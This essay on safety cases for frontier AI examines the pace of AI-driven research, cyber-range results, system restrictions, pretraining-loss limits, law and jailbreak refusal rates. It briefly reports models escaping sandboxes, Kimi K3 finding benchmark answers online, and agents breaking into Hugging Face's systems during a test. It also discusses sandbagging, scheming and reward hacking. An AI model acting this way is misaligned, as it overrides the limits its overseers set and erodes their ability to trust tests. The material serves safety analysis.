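Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's version of the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Even a factor of 1.4 would shorten the 12-month case by more than three months.

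Readers cannot check the rest, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that it could not publish important evidence, and it listed the kinds involved, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and that one METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. These are reasons to treat the factor of two as an informed judgement by people who saw more than they could publish.

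METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This is unfortunate because a developer needs that information to forecast D.

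Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall rate of progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that computing power for experiments is fixed, in which case labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Researchers need still more help to keep up the pace as the easy ideas run out, so she guesses that the figure is now about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

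Stronger models could increase this help further, and Cotra thinks that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The same calculation also gives a reason to doubt this, because AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her figures come from a rough model and depend heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. Even so, a developer making a safety case has no good reason to assume that D will stay at its current value.

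Outsiders may be late to notice a change in D. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one big step and otherwise no change in pace. Adding the company's internal models made the acceleration visible. A regulator who estimates D from released products could therefore set an end date that is too late, especially for risks that arise inside the company before release.

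### A jump in hacking ability

AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

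AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber abilities from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to gentic.news. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed so far above the earlier trend that forecasts became unreliable.

AISI built harder ranges with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

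The range had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models some extra starting access, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The result therefore does not show what an ordinary user could do to a well-guarded company. But an inability argument is about what a model can do without safeguards, and that changed drastically from one model to the next. Anyone relying on a safety case based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have had no warning of the next model's capabilities.

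Part of the jump may come from how people score such tests. Suppose an attack needs 32 steps and a model has the same chance of success at each. At 80% per step, it completes the whole attack less than 0.1% of the time. At 90% it succeeds about 3% of the time, and at 98% about 52%. Steady improvement at each step can therefore look like no progress followed by a sudden jump. Testers get an earlier warning if they record how many steps a model completes, as AISI did for The Last Ones. Developers could do the same with the chains of steps in their own risk models.

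### Choosing a growth rate

A developer writing a safety case has to forecast D, and even well-informed forecasts have recently been too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She had already allowed for faster progress than the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and by early March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative.

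Forecasts have erred in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had found plausible arguments that models would reach eight-hour tasks by August 2025. They did not, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before, with a doubling time of about 135 days that year. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

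A developer can respond by using the fast end of the plausible range instead of the best guess. If D might be anywhere from two to seven months, a case written for four will expire too late if D is shorter and too early if it is longer. Redoing a case too early means some unnecessary testing, but redoing it too late could mean releasing a dangerous model. The fast end is therefore the better choice unless retesting is extremely expensive.

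### Keeping a case current

An alert threshold is one of several devices meant to stop people from relying on an expired safety case. It is a level of ability below the capability threshold at which the developer starts preparing safeguards or testing more thoroughly, and it has to be low enough to leave time for that work. If safeguards take six months to build and ability doubles every four months, the model will gain 1.5 doublings during that time. Adding one more doubling to allow for elicitation puts the alert threshold 2.5 doublings below the capability threshold, or at about 28 hours if the capability threshold is 160 hours. If ability doubles every two months, the alert threshold should be 10 hours, which the model in the example has already reached.

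The interval between tests matters too, because a model could cross the alert threshold the day after a test. With tests every three months, the developer must allow for nine months of progress instead of six, which lowers the alert threshold from 28 hours to about 17. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to retest models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, and a rule that counted only hardware would have missed the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

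People also have to agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's separate threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too uncertain to show whether progress has reached twice the earlier rate. An alert should probably go off when crossing is plausible, because waiting for proof uses up the time the alert was meant to provide.

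Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first figure could signal a change in D before the new models exist. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access so they can check such figures.

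A developer can write one safety case that covers a model and any less capable one, instead of a separate case for each. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model" automating research was very low. But "less capable" has to mean less capable at whatever the risk model requires. A smaller model with more training in virology might be worse at almost everything else and still fall outside a case about biology.

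These cases expire when a stronger model arrives, which can happen before reviewers finish. METR (2026) published its review of the February report on 8 May, a month after AISI had described tests of the stronger Mythos Preview. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but did not think the report had shown this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR based its own conclusion partly on evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

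Some safety cases also try to cover future models. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models covered future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This is efficient if the scope rules out any large gain in ability, but otherwise the company is making claims about a model it has not tested.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of a continuously updated safety case for frontier AI. It borrows from self-driving cars, where engineers attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case and track them after release. Software compares each indicator with its limit and, if the limit is crossed, flags the claims that depend on that indicator. The paper demonstrates this on a safety case for hacking. If the case assumes that a model scores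 below an apprentice and new scaffolding raises its score above that level, the software flags that claim and every claim above it in the tree of claims, and people then decide how to respond.

Software like this could help people notice changes much sooner. But it can track only what someone has chosen to measure, so an attack route missing from the risk model would not trigger an alert. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the first version of the argument still has to be right, particularly for the most severe harms. Updating is also less useful for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights when the safety case expires.

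### Can companies make high-assurance cases in time?

In January 2025, Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, argued that companies probably won't manage to write convincing safety cases for very powerful AI if it arrives soon. He meant systems that outperform top human experts at virtually all mental work, and he judged safety cases against the 0.25% limit on a company's lifetime existential risk. He gave a company that builds such a system within four years less than a 20% chance of making a good enough case. An inability argument would help little, because a system that outperforms the best hackers and biologists has most of the dangerous abilities by definition.

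One obstacle is theft of the model's weights, which Greenblatt thinks would need protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He thinks no company is likely to achieve this within four years, especially without severely hampering its own work. Another obstacle is scheming. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, which he considers perhaps 15% likely, he could imagine lowering his estimate that a model is scheming only to about 3%. To lower that estimate to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence favouring safety by about 13 to 1.

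Control measures might supply some of that evidence. But Greenblatt estimated about a 40% chance that a company could not use control to cut risk tenfold without becoming uncompetitive, and about a 25% chance that it could not cut risk even fourfold. He also expected companies to go ahead without a convincing safety case. A pause might have to last many years, and a company that believes it is more responsible than its rivals has a reason to keep competing, which Greenblatt thinks it often should do.

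AI could do the missing safety research, but the systems that would contribute most might sabotage it. Greenblatt's optimistic calculation assumes one year with systems that triple research labour and another with systems that multiply it by ten. If a company loses half the benefit to delays and other difficulties, this still adds about six years of work, five of them from the stronger systems. The company would need a good safety case for those systems before using them, and would have much less help in making it.

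A safety case could also aim for a lower standard, such as 5% risk. Greenblatt agrees that this is more achievable, though it would probably still need security against the most capable states. He doubts that failing to make such a case would change what most companies do, so he prefers risk analysis, and tests that could produce clear evidence of danger, to tests that are useful only if the result is reassuring. This seems right for a company that will proceed anyway. But a failed safety case has consequences if a regulator can stop the company, and Greenblatt concedes that more optimism about regulation could change his conclusion.

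Nearly half of Greenblatt's four years have now passed, and the assumption of short timelines looks stronger than it did. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is well above what he expected for this year. METR's review of the February report also illustrates his distinction between being safe and being able to show it. The reviewers believed the report's conclusion, but the company's evidence was inadequate, even for a model much weaker than the ones Greenblatt was writing about.

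His description of the companies has held up less well. He wrote that few had officially suggested that slowing down for safety might ever be good. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September 2026 to slow the pace at which it improves its models. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, so Amodei's statement is weak evidence that any company will slow down alone. A slowdown that all the leading developers accepted would lengthen D and give them more of the time that Greenblatt expects them to lack for work on security and scheming.

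## Limits set on purpose

A developer can deliberately impose limits on a model, on the system around it, or on the models it trains next, partly to make the safety case easier to write. These limits are most useful for supporting two premises of the inability argument that testing supports poorly: that a model which failed the tests really lacks the ability, and that nothing will supply the ability later. The developer then needs evidence that the limits hold, and the limits usually make the system less useful.

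### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict text. With data filtering, the developer removes documents about making pathogens more dangerous from the training data, so the model should know little about the subject. The alternative is unlearning, in which the developer trains a finished model further until it stops producing the unwanted knowledge. Unlearning takes much less computation because nobody has to repeat pretraining, and it can deal with a danger that nobody noticed in time. But the knowledge may still be in the weights, where a little more training can bring it back.

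In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of such threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

They then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly two or three thousand books. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have tended to fail within a few dozen steps.

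This result supports the premise that tests would have revealed the ability. When an ordinary model fails a biology test, it may be sandbagging. A model that never read the material has much less knowledge to hide, and the developer can cite the training data as a separate reason to expect the failure. Filtering also supports the premise about what comes later, because an attacker who wants to restore the knowledge has to collect a lot of text and pay for a lot of training.

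However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool found it. The experiments therefore support the claim that a model doesn't know dangerous information, which is weaker than the claim that it can't help someone use it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block some searches and monitor what people paste in. If the weights are public, an attacker can connect the model to a folder of scientific papers.

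The models were also small. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, and only testing would show whether it does. The researchers found no harm to unrelated abilities, but filtering makes a model less useful to vaccine researchers, who need the related ones.

### What a partial cut can support

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to limit hacking ability in a similar way on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up the later stages of training, although nobody had deliberately trained it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the general programming tasks, and published the model's weights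 in November 2026.

To measure the effect, Moonshot gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the source code and a short hint, and allowed three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results along with those of two other downloadable models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
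| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. Filtering probably did less here than in the biology experiments because writing an exploit depends heavily on programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Wallace and colleagues had found that gpt-oss was limited in hacking mainly by a lack of general competence. A developer who wanted to lower the score much further might have to release a model that is worse at programming.

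An 81% success rate cannot support an inability argument. A model with that rate could in principle fall just below a capability threshold of, say, 85%, but with almost no safety margin. An attacker could also try again. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would succeed about 42% of the time on each attempt and the uncut version about 54%, so one or two extra attempts per task would make up the difference. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the model might still fail at some of them however often the attacker tried.

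Releasing this version is probably less dangerous than releasing the uncut version would have been, and that is a good reason to make the cut. But a safety case for the release needs a comparison with not releasing the model at all, and K3.1 Pro is a large step up from its predecessor.

Moonshot's justification is that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so it doesn't extend the frontier of hacking ability. Tests by the British institute AISI are consistent with this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models comparable on three new cyber ranges, and Mythos 5 came out in June, about five months before Kimi's weights became public. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

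An open model that only matches an older closed model can still add risk. Anthropic can monitor Mythos 5's users and withdraw the model, whereas anyone with the necessary computers can train Kimi K3.1 Pro on the security material that Moonshot left out. Moonshot's comparison covers the model as released, but for public weights the important score is the one after a competent attacker has fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues measured this for biology. If cheap fine-tuning brought the score back to 90%, the cut would add almost nothing to a safety case for public weights. It could still help support a case for a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer decides who may fine-tune it.

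### Restricting the system around the model

A developer can also restrict what the model is connected to, what it has permission to do, who may use it, and where, without changing the model itself. These restrictions make a safety argument easier. Lee and colleagues use a government system for evaluating tenders as a case study. Suppose such a system can read bids and enter scores in a form but cannot send messages. A reviewer can then accept that it won't email one company's bid to a competitor, without knowing whether the model is able or inclined to do so. This argument holds only if every way of causing the harm requires an action the system cannot take.

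Restrictions also leave reviewers with less to examine. Two tools that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, such as one that reads private files and one that posts to the web. Ten tools form 1,013 combinations of two or more, while four form only 11. Counting tools can be misleading, however, because an agent that can run any code on a computer with internet access effectively has thousands of them.

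The evidence needed is often more conventional than for a claim about the model, since security engineers have checked permissions for decades. These are some examples for the tender system:

| Restriction | How to check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No tool for sending messages | Try to get data out by every available channel | A tool meant for something else turns out to reach the network |
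| May read only one folder | Try to open other files with the system's credentials | Someone widens the permission to fix an urgent problem |
| Only named staff may use it | Try to log in as an outsider | An attacker steals a password or bribes an employee |
| Only for small contracts | Inspect the logs | Staff find it useful and start using it for large ones |

A limit's reliability depends on what enforces it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that every AI agent should have an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task, and that controls outside the model should enforce them. A file server that rejects requests for other files works even if the model doesn't cooperate, whereas a prompt that says "do not open other files" depends on the model's cooperation.

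All these measures bound what the system may do. What the model can do is unchanged, and in some situations this makes the restriction useless:

- **The weights get out.** A thief or a downloader runs the model with whatever tools they like.
- **The harm is in the words.** A chatbot with no tools at all can still explain how to culture a pathogen to someone who will do the laboratory work.
- **The model can break the restriction.** Constantin reports that the earlier Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online.
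- **Somebody changes the system.** A department may add a tool, or the company that supplies the model may replace it with a stronger one that can get around restrictions its predecessor respected.

A restricted system therefore still needs an inability argument, in this case that the model cannot escape. This may be much easier to show than a general lack of dangerous skills if the model is weak and the restrictions are simple. It becomes harder as models improve at hacking, and a version of Mythos 5.2 has already escaped from AISI's simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm.

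Restricting access to approved users can still let in dangerous people and shut out legitimate ones. Microsoft wants providers to verify the identity of anyone who gets special access to high-risk capabilities, and to watch for signs of misuse afterwards. This should keep out many anonymous criminals. But in the earlier example of the port, most of the risk came from one crane engineer, whose real job and passport would satisfy an identity check. The checks may also exclude an independent security researcher who has no employer to vouch for them.

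People want general-purpose AI because it can do many things, and restrictions reduce what it can do. A coding agent without internet access cannot read the latest documentation, and one that asks permission for every command needs someone there to approve each one. These drawbacks put steady pressure on operators to relax the limits, so the safety case should name who may change them and require a new assessment when someone does.

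### A limit on pretraining loss

Filters and permissions apply to a single model or system. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit, based on pretraining loss, on how far all the leading companies should develop AI.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the second and so on, the loss over N tokens is

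L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and have a loss of zero. A model with a loss of 0.90 gives the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 41%, and one with a loss of 0.69 gives it about 50%. Researchers often report perplexity, e^L, instead of the loss L, which is also called "log-perplexity".

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, publishes the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argues that companies should use the measure for shared safety standards. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposes that companies commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements,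 until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring models' chains of thought. He also wants companies to agree on how to red-team safety cases for such models by the time anyone first uses them.

In a safety case, this kind of limit would support the premise about the future. If all the leading companies kept to it, a developer could argue that no model with much stronger pretraining would appear during the validity period, whether its own or a rival's. A company that limits only itself cannot argue this about its rivals.

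The proposal still lacks detail. OpenAI followed it on 30 November with a call for successive thresholds, at each of which developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company did not specify the first cutoff or what evidence would pass the monitoring check. The cutoff would have to leave plenty of room for error, because loss can fall quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, a company's loss would fall through Pachocki's window, from 0.70 to 0.68, in about seven weeks.

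### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important is that companies measure loss before reinforcement learning. A company can therefore make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparisons, which use Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks:

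| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The longer record also supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that progress.

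Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A safety case therefore cannot use a high loss to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It can use a low loss as an alarm, because a model that predicts text extraordinarily well is probably very capable. OpenAI's loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so such an alarm would have gone off in 2026, though it would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

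The second drawback Kaplan identifies, according to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), is that developers can change the number by arranging training or formatting the test text differently. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to multiply all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and put the remaining 10% on a meaningless token. The model would rank the real tokens exactly as before, but its loss would rise by 0.105, enough to hide about eight months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. Anyone could easily undo the trick by ignoring the meaningless token.

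Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would notice egregious tricks like these. They are less sure about changes that might have an honest purpose, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

Even honest companies get different numbers because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose the losses on a document add up to 900. If one company splits it into 1,000 tokens and another into 1,300, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of documents. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble such a set fairly easily.

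The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its developers did not intend, and it may learn to hide this. Companies already do a lot of reinforcement learning, but a limit would free computing power and staff to do more. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also warned that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

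Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused methods an overhang. Progress would jump if a rival stole the methods, or if the company used them all at once when the limit rose. This is particularly bad for safety cases, because a jump makes the end date of a case hardest to set. Larsen and colleagues would like to limit algorithmic progress as well. They also suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training.

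They still favour a loss limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow progress somewhat and companies could improve the standard later. This seems about right. Kaplan's objections show that a loss limit is incomplete, but Pachocki did include "other measurements". The risk is that companies adopt the loss limit because it is convenient and never agree on the other measurements.

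Kaplan would track capability after all training together with the ability to evade monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would have outside auditors inside the companies check the figures. These measures are much closer than loss to what a safety case has to show, but they depend on good elicitation and on tests that are still hard enough for the models. A company can measure loss without eliciting the model's best performance, which is a reason to keep loss as one of the measures.

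Faisal describes a related proposal by Amodei that companies wait a set number of days after training before using a frontier-advancing model for their own AI research. The wait wouldn't limit the model's capabilities, but it would give testers time to assess them before the model starts helping to build its successor. This matters because several of the risks arise inside the company. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. These pauses delay the companies' own work, but each company decides alone when its pause ends.

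### Limits in law

A law could bind every company in a country, including those that would never sign a voluntary agreement. It would also address the complaint that a company holding back only helps its rivals.

Microsoft wants governments to require testing of the most advanced models and to set "graduated boundaries" for autonomous AI research and development. People could still direct research in which AI assists them, but the limits would become stricter as the AI's autonomy and capability increased. The aim is to prevent AI from building ever more capable AI without meaningful human oversight. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a speed limit for the same purpose in Amodei's principles for legislation.

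Because this approach limits an activity, inspectors can look at who chose the experiments and who approved the results, even when nobody can measure exactly how capable the model is. But human direction is hard to define. A researcher who approves two hundred AI-designed experiments in an afternoon is directing them only in name. A strict definition would slow useful research a great deal, and a loose one would permit almost everything.

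Microsoft also wants legislatures to authorize governments in advance to take tougher measures. Officials could begin by demanding information, tests and safeguards, and go as far as restricting access to computing power. Legislatures often need years to pass a law, whereas a safety case may stay valid for only a few months, so waiting for each danger to appear before legislating would be too slow. But officials would get broad power over a technology they may not understand well, and they could use that power too late or against the wrong company. Restricting computing power would also do little about a dangerous model that people had already downloaded.

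The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of several listed "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. The argument for banning precursors is that a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect only after someone had built it, when enforcement could be impossible. It is also easier to test for a specific trait than to decide whether a system is superintelligent.

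The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. This is a serious problem for any law based on traits, because a general-purpose model may acquire them without anyone intending it, as Kimi K3.1 Pro acquired its hacking skill. If the trait is closely tied to something useful, such as programming, a strict ban also removes the useful ability. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That version would not affect most current products, but it would require the same difficult distinction between assisted and autonomous research.

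A ban on traits would also give developers a legal incentive to test badly. They could use an inability argument as a defence against prosecution, while eliciting a model's full ability might reveal that the model is illegal. Legislators could counter this by having someone other than the developer run the tests and by punishing developers who fail to look for the trait as well as those whose models have it.

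## What must be argued once a limit is passed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models that they could no longer say were incapable of helping to cause a catastrophe. They argue that these models are safe mainly by pointing to their safeguards, the measures that keep a capable system from causing harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, explains that a developer can argue a model is safe from misuse because it lacks the ability an attacker needs, but once the model has that ability, the developer must show that particular measures stop attackers from using it.

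### The limits that developers have given up

Anthropic gave up an inability claim in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against its use for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called this a precaution. It had not established that the model had passed the capability threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for every earlier model. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" in biology, although it also lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

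In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its framework. Less than a month later, it concluded that Astra had this ability.

| Date | Model | Field | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Weapons of mass destruction | Cannot rule out that it is past the threshold |
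| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology | Treat as High, without definitive evidence |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's first High-rated model in this field | Hacking | Treat as High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Hacking | Cannot rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Hacking | Meets Critical |

A model's capability level determines when the company needs safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

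OpenAI had another reason for caution, because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August. Giving up an inability claim can evidently take a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

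### Having an ability and not being able to rule it out

When a developer says it cannot rule out an ability, it is describing its evidence rather than what the model can do. One working attack can show that a model has an ability, and OpenAI had several for Astra. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them together, so that it could run commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

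Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While taking the new test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. After results like these, nobody needs to argue about elicitation or proxy tasks, since better elicitation could only raise the estimate of its capability.

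"Cannot rule out" is a weaker position, and more testing could resolve it either way. The developer might find that the model fails at a necessary step and return to an inability argument. Until then, the developer should write the safety case as if the model had the ability.

If a company counts doubt about whether its model has a dangerous ability as partial evidence of safety, its risk estimate can rise sharply when that doubt is resolved. Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can do something dangerous and a 1% chance that attackers will get past the safeguards. It could multiply the two and report a risk of 0.3%. If the next test shows that the model does have the ability, the estimate rises to 1%, even though the safeguards have not changed. For Astra, the doubt lasted 25 days, so a company that had counted on the 30% would have had very little time to improve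 its safeguards.

False alarms also do harm, mostly to legitimate users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to advanced security work. They slowed down some people who were trying to fix the kind of flaw that the safeguards are meant to stop attackers from exploiting.

### How much work it takes to get past the safeguards

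On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but an attacker who fails can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed against Astra and two or three against Sol. The extra nine or ten messages might take a few minutes.

A refusal rate is therefore of little use in judging risk until someone works out how much each failure sets the attacker back. OpenAI combines refusals with automatic classifiers, stricter rules for accounts that look risky, and later checks for abuse. If every failed attempt had a one in five chance of getting the account banned, the attacker would need about three accounts on average to succeed against Astra. Opening those accounts could take much longer than typing the messages, especially if each account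 needs a different identity.

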